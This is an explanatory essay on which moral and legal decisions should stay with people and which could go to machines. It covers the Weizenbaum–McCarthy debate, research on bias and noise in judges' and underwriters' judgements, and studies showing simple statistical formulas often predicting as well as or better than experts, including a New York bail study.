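# Human and machine judgement on ethics and fairness: which decisions should remain with people

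## What is the argument for leaving the largest decisions to people?

Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and armies use computers to help decide what happens to people. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how far this should go. A common view is that people, despite their prejudices and incomplete information, understand fairness and morality in a way machines do not, and that society should therefore leave its largest decisions to people. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the classic case for this view in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

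A bail hearing contains most parts of the problem. Suppose police have arrested a man for burglary, and a judge must either send him home until his trial or hold him in jail. The judge is given his risk score, 4 on a scale of 6, and about one in five past defendants with that score missed a court date. That figure is a prediction, an estimate of a fact not yet known. The judge still has to ask whether that chance justifies weeks in a cell for someone the law presumes innocent, who may lose his job and whose daughter has nobody else at home. Judgement means weighing facts and values like this to reach a conclusion about a particular case. A clerk could reach the same judgement, but it becomes a decision only when the judge, who has the authority to put it into effect, signs the order.

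The score comes from a statistical model, a formula or trained system that predicts an outcome from the recorded features of a case. Its builders collect the files of many past defendants, with features such as age, pending charges and earlier missed court dates, and note who came back to court. A computer then finds the weights for these features that bring the model's estimates closest to what happened. In the simplest models, the computer multiplies a new defendant's features by their weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability or a point on a scale. Anything nobody recorded, such as the daughter, has no effect on the score.

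A language model is an AI system that answers questions in words, including moral questions. Engineers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of numerical settings until it predicts the next word fragment well. Further training on examples and ratings steers it towards answers that people find useful. To answer a question, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Recent models often produce lengthy working before the answer. A risk score gives the judge only a prediction, and the judge decides what to do with it. If the judge asks a language model whether the man should go home, the output may be a recommendation with reasons. That has the form of a judgement, whether or not any weighing of values produced it.

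Bias is consistent error in one direction, and noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case. Suppose the true chance of a missed court date is 20%. Three judges who all put it at 35% share a bias. If they instead put it at 5%, 20% and 35%, their average is right, but their judgements are noisy, and whether the man is released depends on which judge hears his case. A statistical model can also be biased, for instance by skewed records. But a fixed formula always gives the same score for the same features, while a language model may not, because it often selects its words partly at random.

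Fairness ordinarily means treating people alike unless a relevant difference separates them. Researchers who study risk scores need something they can calculate, so they use a fairness criterion, a precise condition a decision rule must meet to count as fair between groups. For example, a score of 4 should correspond to the same chance of missing a court date for black defendants as for white ones. Choosing which condition a court should adopt is a moral question. Empathy is understanding what another person feels (cognitive empathy) or feeling it with them (affective empathy). Social cohesion means trust, a sense of belonging and willingness to cooperate among members of a society. Even an accurate decision can damage social cohesion if the people subject to it do not accept how it was made.

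### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People are biased and can handle only a little data.
2. Machines can handle far more.
3. People grasp fairness, empathy and morality, and machines do not.
4. Society's largest decisions, such as whether to go to war or what to punish, turn on fairness, empathy and morality.
5. Therefore those decisions should stay with people.

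Premises 1 and 2 are empirical concessions. Taken alone, they favour the machine, so the argument depends mostly on premise 3. That premise is also partly empirical, since researchers can test whether a system's answers to moral questions match those of thoughtful people. But test scores cannot settle the philosophical question of whether matching answers amount to a grasp of morality.

Premises 1 and 3 are also in tension, because they describe the same people. A judge may know that skin colour is no ground for detention and still detain black defendants more often. "Grasp" in premise 3 therefore has to mean knowing the standard, even if one fails to meet it. But then a machine might meet the standard more often than the judge without knowing it, and anyone who relies on premise 3 needs to explain why knowing the standard should matter more than meeting it.

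Premise 4 is partly descriptive and partly moral. A cabinet deciding on war needs to know how many missiles the other side has, and it needs to decide which deaths it could justify. The claim that the second question should govern the decision is a moral one. To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs the moral premise that whoever best understands fairness and morality should make the decisions that depend on them. People who make the argument often leave this premise unstated. Because it assigns decisions by skill, it also implies that a machine should make the decision if engineers built one that understood fairness better than any judge.

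Better answers from machines would not by themselves refute the case for leaving the largest decisions to people, because that case may also rest on moral claims. Perhaps the state owes a defendant a decision by a moral equal, or somebody must be accountable if the decision turns out wrong. Lawmakers also need legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others, which differs from skill in making them. A usurper may be wiser than the parliament he dissolved and still have no right to govern.

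*Can Should Computers Replace Judges*, an essay in legal theory, isolates reasons of this kind with a thought experiment. It assumes that an algorithm covers every rule, principle and precedent, so that even the hardest case has an answer in existing law, and that a computer giving those answers leaves no room for human discretion. It then considers what society would lose or gain. Because the computer is assumed to apply the law correctly, the loss cannot come from legal mistakes. The thought experiment is limited, though, because if the law already contains an answer to every case, people weighed the values earlier, when they made the law. A bail judge whose statute speaks of "reasonable" conditions still has some of that weighing to do.

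### Weizenbaum's "ought not" and "cannot"

Weizenbaum came to the question through his own program, the 1966 chatbot ELIZA. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) describes how it scanned each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one and applied a rule that turned the sentence into a reply. Because "everybody" ranked above "I", a user who complained about everybody might be asked "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to do most of the talking, so the program needed almost no knowledge of the world. People still confided in it, which startled Weizenbaum. ELIZA is good evidence of how readily people credit a machine with understanding, but it offers little evidence about what later machines can do, since it relied on a few tricks that Weizenbaum had explained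 in print.

Weizenbaum's objection does not depend on machines making mistakes. In the central passage of his book, which Berry quotes at length in *Judging Computation* (2024), he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may even get some of them right. "The point is that they ought not be given such tasks," he wrote, because they would always reach their results on bases that no human being should accept. He reserved the word "judgment" for people and called what a computer does calculation. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) quotes an equally firm line, that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become.

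Other passages by Weizenbaum do concern ability. He wrote that however intelligent computers become, their intelligence will always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Joesph Weizenbaum*). He explained why in *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976). He saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could in principle become, but he argued that some human affairs must remain foreign to it because it acquires its knowledge through a different experience of the world from a human being's. On this view, a machine could reason better than any judge in the country and still lack a person's understanding of what it is like to be locked in a cell.

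The passage in *Judging Computation* ends with an even weaker claim. Since nobody now has a way of making computers wise, Weizenbaum concluded, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" means the prohibition could lapse. So the book contains a permanent version of premise 3 (machines will never understand), a provisional one (they are not wise yet), and a moral claim that needs no premise about skill. Readers who cite Weizenbaum for the conclusion should say which they mean, because a capable enough machine would refute the provisional version but not the moral claim.

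Weizenbaum worked out the moral claim most fully for psychotherapy. In his response to McCarthy, he opposed machine therapy even if it "cured" people, and compared it with prefrontal lobotomy, which also "cures" certain disorders but also does harm. He wrote that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance in order to cut, but should keep some sense of the patient as a whole person, and that nobody should lead the patient to see himself as a mere object. He feared that therapy by computer would necessarily do that. He presented this as a belief and offered no evidence for it, though a study of patients could at least partly check it.

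Another of Weizenbaum's reasons was responsibility. As Berry quotes him, he had warned in 1972 that no human would answer any more for "what the machine says", which would leave people with no basis for challenging it. The man at the bail hearing can ask the judge for reasons and appeal against them. He might be able to do the same with a computer's decision if the court named an official to answer for it and that official could find out how the computer had reached it.

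### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who had named artificial intelligence and directed Stanford's laboratory for it, attacked Weizenbaum's book in a review entitled "An Unreasonable Book". The review appeared in *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical reports* in November 1976, together with reviews by his Stanford colleagues Bruce Buchanan and Joshua Lederberg. McCarthy complained that Weizenbaum made extreme statements and later contradicted them, which made his position hard to determine. McCarthy saw no objection to a computer therapist that cured people. He also observed that if a task is wrong in itself, computers should not do it either. Weizenbaum agreed, and his own minimal rule for computer scientists, as Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) records it, was "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do". This rule covers only what nobody should do, so it does not reserve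 any tasks for people.

McCarthy had a strong case that Weizenbaum's book was vague. Stephen Downes sets out Weizenbaum's two tests for work that scientists should refuse. The first is that the very thought of the work ought to disgust every civilised person, and the second is that it would have irreversible side effects which nobody could entirely foresee. Weizenbaum's example for the second was automatic speech recognition, which he expected governments to use for eavesdropping. That fear was reasonable, but the test would also have ruled out dictation software and automatic captions for deaf viewers. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, pointed out that almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport would fail it too. The complaint about contradictions has also lasted. Sarasin (2022) reread the whole book more than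 forty years later and found it sweeping and contradictory.

McCarthy also objected to blaming reason for bad programs. He argued in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) that when a computer gives wrong answers because someone put wrong assumptions into it, the fault lies with the assumptions, whether they are in the data or the program itself. He is right about such errors. If a risk score misleads because the arrest records behind it are skewed, the court has a reason to get better records or another model, but not yet a reason to give up calculation. However, this does not rebut the claim that even a correct calculation would be the wrong way to settle the matter.

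McCarthy disputed the idea that computers are shut out of human affairs because their experience of life differs from people's. He pointed out that many people who are both deaf and blind arrive at a view of the world surprisingly like everyone else's. This shows that people can reach understanding from very limited sensory input, but it is weaker evidence about machines, because a deaf and blind child still has a human body, feels hunger and pain, and grows up among people who care for her. In *Reply to Weizenbaum* (1986), McCarthy set no limit on how well a program might one day understand human beings, but he called this "just an opinion" and said the problem was not ripe for attack.

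Weizenbaum had the stronger argument in the exchange over the word "cure". McCarthy answered the lobotomy comparison by saying that lobotomy does not cure, because it destroys essential parts of the personality. But that definition depends on a moral judgement about which losses disqualify a treatment. Someone has to make that judgement before any trial can show that a program cures, and the trial cannot settle it for them. Likewise, in bail decisions, a computer can reduce missed court dates only after someone has decided how many days in jail one missed date is worth.

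Buchanan took a position between the two. He doubted that treating someone as less than a whole person is always wrong, since it is desirable to treat people as anonymous in an election. He drew on Weizenbaum's book for a test of whether a manager uses a program competently, which is that the manager understands the basis of its output and remains able and willing to override it. Buchanan also noted that the case against computers, taken to its extreme, implies that the worst human decision-maker is better qualified for social decisions than the best program anyone could write. Someone who holds the moral claim can consistently accept this by saying that qualification to decide doesn't depend on results. But they then have to say how many more people a court may wrongly jail to keep the decision with a human being, and Weizenbaum gave no figure or way to arrive at one.

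## How biased and inconsistent is human judgement?

What a society gives up by keeping a decision with people depends on how far they go wrong, and on whether they all go wrong in the same direction. Statisticians usually measure this by taking the distance of each judgement from the correct answer, squaring it and averaging the squares. The result, the mean squared error, splits exactly into two parts:

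mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error. Noise is the standard deviation of the judgements, a measure of how widely they scatter around their own average.

Suppose the right sentence for a burglar is 4 years, and five judges who read the same file propose 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 years. Their average is 5, so the bias is 1 year. Their errors are −2, 0, 1, 2 and 4 years, and the squares of these average 5, which is the mean squared error. The proposals differ from their own average by −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3 years. The squares of these deviations average 4, and the noise is the square root of that, 2 years. The mean squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared, or 5 = 1² + 2². This holds for any set of judgements, because each error is the bias plus a deviation from the average, and the deviations sum to zero. In this example, training that removed all the bias would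 cut the mean squared error from 5 to 4, while halving the noise would cut it to 2.

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied bias for most of his career, told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that he was struck by how much noise there was and how little people knew about it. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein suggest a reason in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, using the example of teams shooting at targets. When a team's shots all land low and to the left, which illustrates bias, an onlooker can predict the next shot and look for a cause, such as a bent sight. Scattered shots, which illustrate noise, don't suggest a cause in this way. Yet noise is easier to measure than bias. Someone who sees only the back of the target can't tell where the bullseye is but can see how far apart the holes are. Similarly, researchers can measure how much judges disagree without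 knowing the correct sentence for a case.

The formula also makes the moral assumption that a sentence two years too long is exactly as bad as one two years too short. Anyone who thinks wrongful imprisonment is worse than undue leniency needs a different measure, and the split may not hold under it.

### Noise in sentencing, insurance and asylum

Noise has several sources, and strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* gives an example of each. Some judges are harsher than others overall (level noise). Two insurance underwriters may price a particular policy differently (pattern noise). A radiologist may read the same mammogram differently on different days (occasion noise).

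Two judges and two offenders are enough to separate level noise, which comes from judges' general severity, from pattern noise, which comes from how each judge reacts to each crime. If Judge A gives a burglar and a fraudster 6 years each, while Judge B gives the burglar 2 years and the fraudster 6, A is 2 years harsher on average. If the judges differed only in general severity, A would be 2 years harsher on each offender, but they agree about the fraudster and are 4 years apart on the burglar. Measured as variance, half of the noise is level noise and half is pattern noise. Where each judge sees each case only once, occasion noise is mixed in with pattern noise. To measure occasion noise, researchers would have to show a judge the same case twice without the judge recognising it.

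In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe a "noise audit", in which several professionals independently judge the same cases. Executives at an insurance company wrote realistic case descriptions, and the company's underwriters each set a premium. The executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The typical difference was 55% of the pair's average. If one underwriter set a premium of $9,500, for example, another might set one of $16,700. Customers couldn't know this because each saw only one quotation. In a ​quotation in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman says he is especially concerned about randomness among people whom an organisation assumes to be interchangeable.

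The book also cites a 1981 study in which 208 United States federal judges proposed sentences for the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The judges unanimously chose prison in only 3 of the 16 cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years and the noise was 3.4 years. Differences in judges' general severity, called level noise, made up about half of the squared noise, so correcting for them perfectly would have left the other half, pattern noise, in place. The study shows how far trained professionals can diverge when the law leaves them free to do so. Its figures do not describe American courts today, because the judges read short descriptions without meeting a defendant and answered before federal sentencing guidelines came into force in 1987.

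In *Refugee Roulette*, a study of real asylum decisions, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) concluded that the outcome of a claim depends largely on which official decides it, and that the most important moment is often when a clerk assigns the case at random. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Such comparisons are informative because random assignment gives the judges of one court a similar mix of strong and weak claims over many cases. The figures don't show which judge was closer to the law, but the two cannot both have been applying the same standard correctly.

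Some of the variation follows judges' gender and work experience. In the study's figures, charted in Pickens's *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (2019), female judges granted asylum in 54% of cases and male judges in 37%. Among judges who had worked for non-governmental organisations, the rates were 64% and 43%. These are averages over many courts, so part of the gap could reflect which courts women sit in. A decade after the study, the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies' *Recent TRAC Reports Reinforce the Conclusion that Asylum Decision-Making Remains Arbitrary* (2017) reported that new data from Syracuse University confirmed that the disparities had persisted.

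Consistency alone would not make these judges good, since a judge who refused every applicant would have no occasion noise. *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which uses half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, therefore proposes testing for indifference by measuring how well a statistician can predict a ruling before the judge has heard the case. If the prediction is nearly always right, the facts that come out at the hearing probably have little influence on the outcome.

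### Bias in hiring

To find bias, researchers need to know what an unbiased decision would look like. In hiring, they can avoid this problem by sending employers applications that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 fictitious applications in pairs for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They randomly gave one applicant in each pair a distinctively black name and the other a distinctively white one. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with black names.

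A name may also suggest a rich or poor family, so employers could have been reacting to class. Kline and colleagues checked this by comparing first names within each racial group, and found no significant differences in how often employers responded. The racial gap of about 2 percentage points is proportionally smaller than in most earlier experiments, perhaps because very large companies discriminate less.

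Companies differed widely in how much they discriminated. The fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that black applicants lost, and the researchers could identify with high confidence 23 companies that discriminated. For gender, the average gap was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A woman turned away by a company that favours men has faced bias, even though the biases cancel out across the labour market and look like noise in the national figures. So whether an error counts as bias or noise depends on whose judgements one averages.

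Kline and colleagues thought screening algorithms were unlikely to explain why these gaps differed between companies, because the gaps varied little with which outside firm supplied the hiring website. Companies that contacted applicants from a few central phone numbers had much smaller racial gaps, which suggests that an organisation can reduce bias by changing its procedures while people still make the decisions.

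### The Israeli parole boards

The best-known study of inconsistency in judges is also one of the most doubtful. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, by eight Israeli judges. The judges heard about 23 cases a day, for roughly six minutes each, and took two meal breaks. They ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of the day and after each break. The rate then fell almost to zero before the next break.

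Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions tire a judge, who then defaults to refusing, the easier option. Refusals did seem easier, since they took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 7.4 for favourable rulings, and their written verdicts were about half as long. The rise in refusals over a session remained after controlling for the gravity of the crime, earlier imprisonment, time served and the availability of a rehabilitation programme. It would be a striking case of occasion noise if the prisoners heard late in a session had cases as good as those heard early.

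Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, argued that the order of cases could explain why parole boards granted fewer requests just before a break. They collected 227 further decisions, interviewed lawyers, officials and a parole judge, and learned that the order was not random. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, recounts that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and that prisoners without a lawyer usually came last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, against 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Danziger and colleagues replied that the effect of breaks remained when they took legal representation into account, but Chatziathanasiou points out that they did not report how much of it remained.

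The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, calculated that a fall from 65% to 5% is a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect in psychology. When 23 laboratories tested whether mental effort depletes people's self-control, they found a difference of 0.04, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The psychologist Daniel Lakens, in Nautilus' *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, dismissed the parole finding, arguing that no psychological mechanism could produce so large an effect. That goes too far, since an implausible result is a reason to look for another cause, and Glöckner found a possible one.

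Glöckner simulated a judge who never tires or makes a mistake, but who does not start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. Favourable rulings take longer, so fewer of them fit into the last minutes. With five minutes left, there was time for 46% of the unfavourable cases but only 12% of the favourable ones. The postponed cases came first after the break, which raised the share of favourable rulings at that point. The simulated curve looked much like the real one. This result depends on the judge or the staff being able to guess a case's length, and Danziger and colleagues say the judges did not know the details of upcoming cases. When Glöckner removed this foresight, a smaller drop of roughly 15% remained because of the original study's practice of leaving out the last 5% of cases in each session.

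Chatziathanasiou concludes that there is no "hungry judge" effect. The evidence supports the slightly weaker conclusion that nobody has shown one. He also objects to how writers on artificial intelligence in law have used the hungry judge study, because almost any software would look like an improvement on judges who jailed people because they were hungry. He does not deny that judges can be biased, and cites research which found that judges appointed by Republican presidents gave black defendants longer sentences than similar defendants of other races.

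Other evidence of occasion noise is more modest, and some of it is disputed. According to *Heat and law enforcement*, courts imposed terms of confinement about 6.5% longer on days with a mean temperature above 90°F, and dismissed just under 5% fewer cases. An earlier study reported that American immigration judges ruled for fewer applicants on hotter days, but the legal scholar Holger Spamann could not reproduce that result with a larger sample. The asylum and sentencing figures better support premise 1, the concession that people judge with biases, because they show large differences between judges rather than changes in one judge's mood.

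### Moral judgement

All these decisions mix facts with values. Experiments on purely moral questions suggest that people go wrong about values too, which makes it hard to argue that their mistakes are mostly about facts.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by failing to act. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a disease that kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but sometimes has fatal side effects. Many would not vaccinate a child unless the vaccine's death rate was well below the disease's. Some philosophers defend a moral difference between doing harm and allowing it, and calling every such preference a bias assumes they are wrong. But their defence is weak in this example, because the same child faces both risks and refusing a vaccine less deadly than the disease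 makes that child more likely to die.

People are also surprisingly insensitive to the number of victims. In a well-known survey from the early 1990s, researchers asked different groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. One could explain this by saying that people have a fixed sum to give to birds. That explanation does not fit a later experiment on human lives, in which people were more willing to support saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 than the same number in a camp of 250,000. The refugees' lives were worth as much in either camp, and only the proportion saved had changed. (Partiality towards a single victim whose story one knows is a matter for the discussion of empathy.)

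Training in ethics may not make people's moral judgements more consistent. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman asked professional philosophers and other people to judge pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order. In one dilemma, a bystander can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In another, he can save the five only by pushing a man into its path. Those who read about the push first were more likely to judge the two acts alike, and philosophers were about as susceptible to this effect as everyone else.

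The order of the cases also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. If the first case had simply taught them something relevant to the second, both groups should have reached the same views once they had read everything. In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman added a choice between rescue plans for 600 people threatened by a disease. Philosophers were more willing to choose the plan with a certain outcome when told that 200 people would be saved than when told that 400 would die, although these are the same outcome. The effects persisted when philosophers were asked to reflect before answering, and even among those with specialist knowledge.

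These results matter for premise 3, which says that people have a grasp of morality. Schwitzgebel and Cushman chose hard cases, so their results give no reason to doubt that people know torture for fun is wrong. But society's largest decisions are often hard cases too. If a cabinet would approve a war plan when told how many lives it would save, but reject the same plan when told how many people would die, it is not following any moral standard that its members would defend.

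### Judging with little information

Premise 1 also includes the claim that people can handle only a little data. Working memory, the information a person can hold in mind at once, is small. The psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items in 1956, and later estimates are closer to four. But an item can be a whole familiar pattern. A chess master can recall a position from a real game after a few seconds because she sees a handful of known formations, but she loses most of her advantage over weaker players when the pieces are placed at random. An experienced judge may likewise take in "first burglary, steady job, no violence" as one pattern. This saves effort but makes it easy to overlook a detail that does not fit. The Israeli parole judges, who heard the facts of a case only when the prisoner came in, had about six minutes to notice such a detail.

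Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, built a theory of choice on such limits in the 1950s. He argued that people choose sensibly within the information, time and computing power they have, which he called bounded rationality. Instead of comparing every option, they often set a standard and take the first option that meets it, which he called satisficing. Someone selling a house might decide to accept the first offer above a certain price, since the best conceivable buyer might never appear. Computers have limits too, since no machine can work through every possible game of chess. Premise 2, that machines can handle far more data, therefore describes a difference of degree.

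The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accepts the limits but argues that using less information does not always make judgement worse. His best-known example is a rule called take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person starts with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city is the national capital. If that clue separates the cities, the person chooses and ignores everything else; otherwise, they try the next clue. In 1999 Gigerenzer and his colleagues Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein compared this rule with multiple regression, a standard method that weighs all the clues together, on 20 real-world problems. Regression was slightly more accurate on the data used to fit it, with 77% correct against 75%, but take-the-best was more accurate on new data, with 71% against 68%.

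The decomposition of error into bias and noise explains how a simple rule can predict better than regression. A prediction method has a kind of noise too, because it would learn somewhat different weights from a different sample of past cases. A simple rule is often biased because it leaves out things that matter, but it has few settings to learn, so chance features of the sample change it little. Regression is less biased but has more settings, and when it has few cases to learn from, it fits some chance features of the sample as if they were real patterns. Simple rules therefore tend to predict better when records are scarce, when one clue outweighs all the others together, or when the clues largely repeat one another. Regression tends to predict better when there are many records and many clues that each add a little. Large court systems keep records on that scale, so Gigerenzer's result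 supports simple rules less strongly for bail decisions than for a cabinet's decisions about a new kind of war.

A simple rule also has to use the right information. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami studied bail decisions in two London courts and found in 2003 that a very short rule described them well. Magistrates mostly took the restrictive option if the prosecution had asked for it, or if the police or an earlier court had already imposed it. Such a rule is quick and fairly consistent, but it leaves out nearly everything about the defendant and passes on any bias in the earlier decisions.

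## When do statistical models predict better than people?

Decades before Gigerenzer compared one formula with another, psychologists had begun comparing formulas with experts. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, distinguished two ways of making a prediction from a person's file. In clinical prediction, an expert reads the test scores and case history and forms an estimate, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the information, and anyone who applies it correctly gets the same answer. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both methods on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. Statistical prediction did at least as well as clinical prediction in nearly all of them.

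Some clinicians called the contest between clinical and statistical prediction artificial, arguing that a good clinician uses both. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with showing that the conflict was real. If a formula predicts that a patient will attempt suicide and his psychiatrist predicts that he won't, the hospital can act on only one of the predictions.

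Later studies mostly came out the same way. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did so in 6% to 16%. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) had earlier counted 64 wins for the formula, 8 for the experts and 64 near ties in 136 studies. Grove and Meehl thought some of the experts' wins were due to chance and others to information the formula lacked. The usual result is therefore a tie or a modest win for the formula, and a tie still favours the formula if it costs less than an expert's time.

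### Why crude formulas win

The formulas that predicted better than people were often very simple. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes gives an example from his own department at the University of Oregon. An admissions committee had rated applicants for graduate study, and some years later the teaching staff rated the admitted students. The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A regression on three facts (an exam score, undergraduate grades and how selective the student's college was) reached 0.38, and giving the three facts equal weight reached 0.48. The committee's figure is based on only 23 students, because its rating scale kept changing, but the pattern is typical of this research.

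Weighting facts equally requires first putting them on a common scale. Dawes compares an applicant who has an exam score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants scored between 500 and 800 on the exam and had averages between 3.0 and 4.0. If each figure is rescaled so that the bottom of its range is 0 and the top is 1, the first applicant gets 0.83 + 0.30 = 1.13 and the second gets 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30, so the second ranks higher. Dawes rescaled by how widely the figures spread, but the idea is the same. Someone comparing the two files by eye has to weigh 70 exam points against 0.4 grade points with no clear idea of how they compare.

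Adding up works because several weak clues make a fairly strong one. If each of M clues has an average correlation *a* with the outcome, and the clues have an average correlation *b* with one another, then the correlation between their sum and the outcome is

M*a* / √(M + M(M − 1)*b*)

With three clues, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, this comes to 0.9 / √4.2, or about 0.44. The exact weights matter little. For two unrelated clues X and Y, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80.

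Psychologists also built models of the experts themselves. They fitted a regression to an expert's own predictions, without using the true outcomes, and then let the regression predict in the expert's place. The copy usually beat the original. In one study it did so for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who were trying to tell psychosis from neurosis. Dawes collected the average correlations with the truth from several such studies:

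| What they predicted | Experts or students | Model of each person | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later staff ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The copy applies the expert's average policy to every case, which removes the noise. The expert's particular weights add little. Dawes tested this with weights that a computer drew at random, after he had fixed only whether each clue should count for or against. He had already reported in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that such models beat real judges, and in the table they do about as well as the copies or better. They did well because each clue counted in the right direction and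 was applied the same way every time.

But somebody has to know which clues to collect, and experts are good at this. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each and then rated how severe the disease was. The overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined the features did predict survival. The doctors had picked out the right features but combined them poorly. The formula could not have replaced them, because it relied on the features they recorded.

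### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known reason for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Few people in the formula's records had broken legs, so the formula doesn't account for the injury, but anyone can see that he will stay at home. In the bail example, the father's relationship with his daughter might be a similar reason to overrule the formula if it makes him much less likely to flee.

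Cases that justify overruling a formula are rare, and experts think they see them more often than they do. Suppose a formula is right in 80% of cases and an expert reverses 10 of its predictions. She improves on the formula only if more than 5 of those 10 were wrong, so she has to pick cases in which its error rate is more than two and a half times the usual 20%. In a 1989 review in the journal *Science*, Dawes, Meehl and the psychologist David Faust concluded that experts who were free to depart from a formula generally overturned more correct predictions than wrong ones.

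Experience does not easily correct this. Dawes thought that people remember the striking exception ("I knew someone once who...") better than the many cases in which the rule held. People can also make their own predictions come true. A waiter who expects a poor tip from a table may serve it badly, get a poor tip and take this as proof of his insight.

The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude from this research that, in some high-stakes cases, experts would do better to hand their caseload to "a simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve" and accept the child's answer. This is a fair conclusion about predictions like those in these studies, where somebody has recorded the facts and later finds out what happened, but it doesn't settle what to do with the prediction.

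### The New York bail study

Most of the early research could check predictions only for people who had been admitted, hired or released, which is a serious limitation in court decisions. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) found a partial solution in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They studied bail because the decision is supposed to rest on a prediction and has few other aims. They chose New York City because it had many cases and its data showed which ones the same judge had heard. Unlike the law in most states, New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, so "crime" in the study's main results means a missed court date.

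Their 2017 working paper covers 758,027 people who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and went before a judge for a bail decision. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The team set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check, trained a model on 80% of the rest and tested it on the other 20%. The model used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race. It consisted of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the defendant had missed court before. The computer fitted each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones and added up the results.

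Judges and the model disagreed most about the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% whom the model rated most likely to miss court, and 56.3% of those released did miss it. This does not prove that judges misjudged the risk, since they may have recognized it but accepted it because they thought jail was so harmful. Knowing whether the defendants they jailed were even riskier would help show which explanation is right, but nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

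The team solved this problem by comparing stricter and more lenient judges. As in the asylum courts, judges in the same courthouse see similar defendants over time, here because cases go to whoever is on duty. Of every 1,000 defendants, the most lenient fifth of judges jailed 171 and released 829. The next most lenient fifth jailed about 66 more. If these judges had ranked defendants as the model does, all 66 would have come from the riskiest 12%. In fact only about 22 did. The judges jailed about 44 people whom the model rated as lower risk, while releasing others it rated as higher risk.

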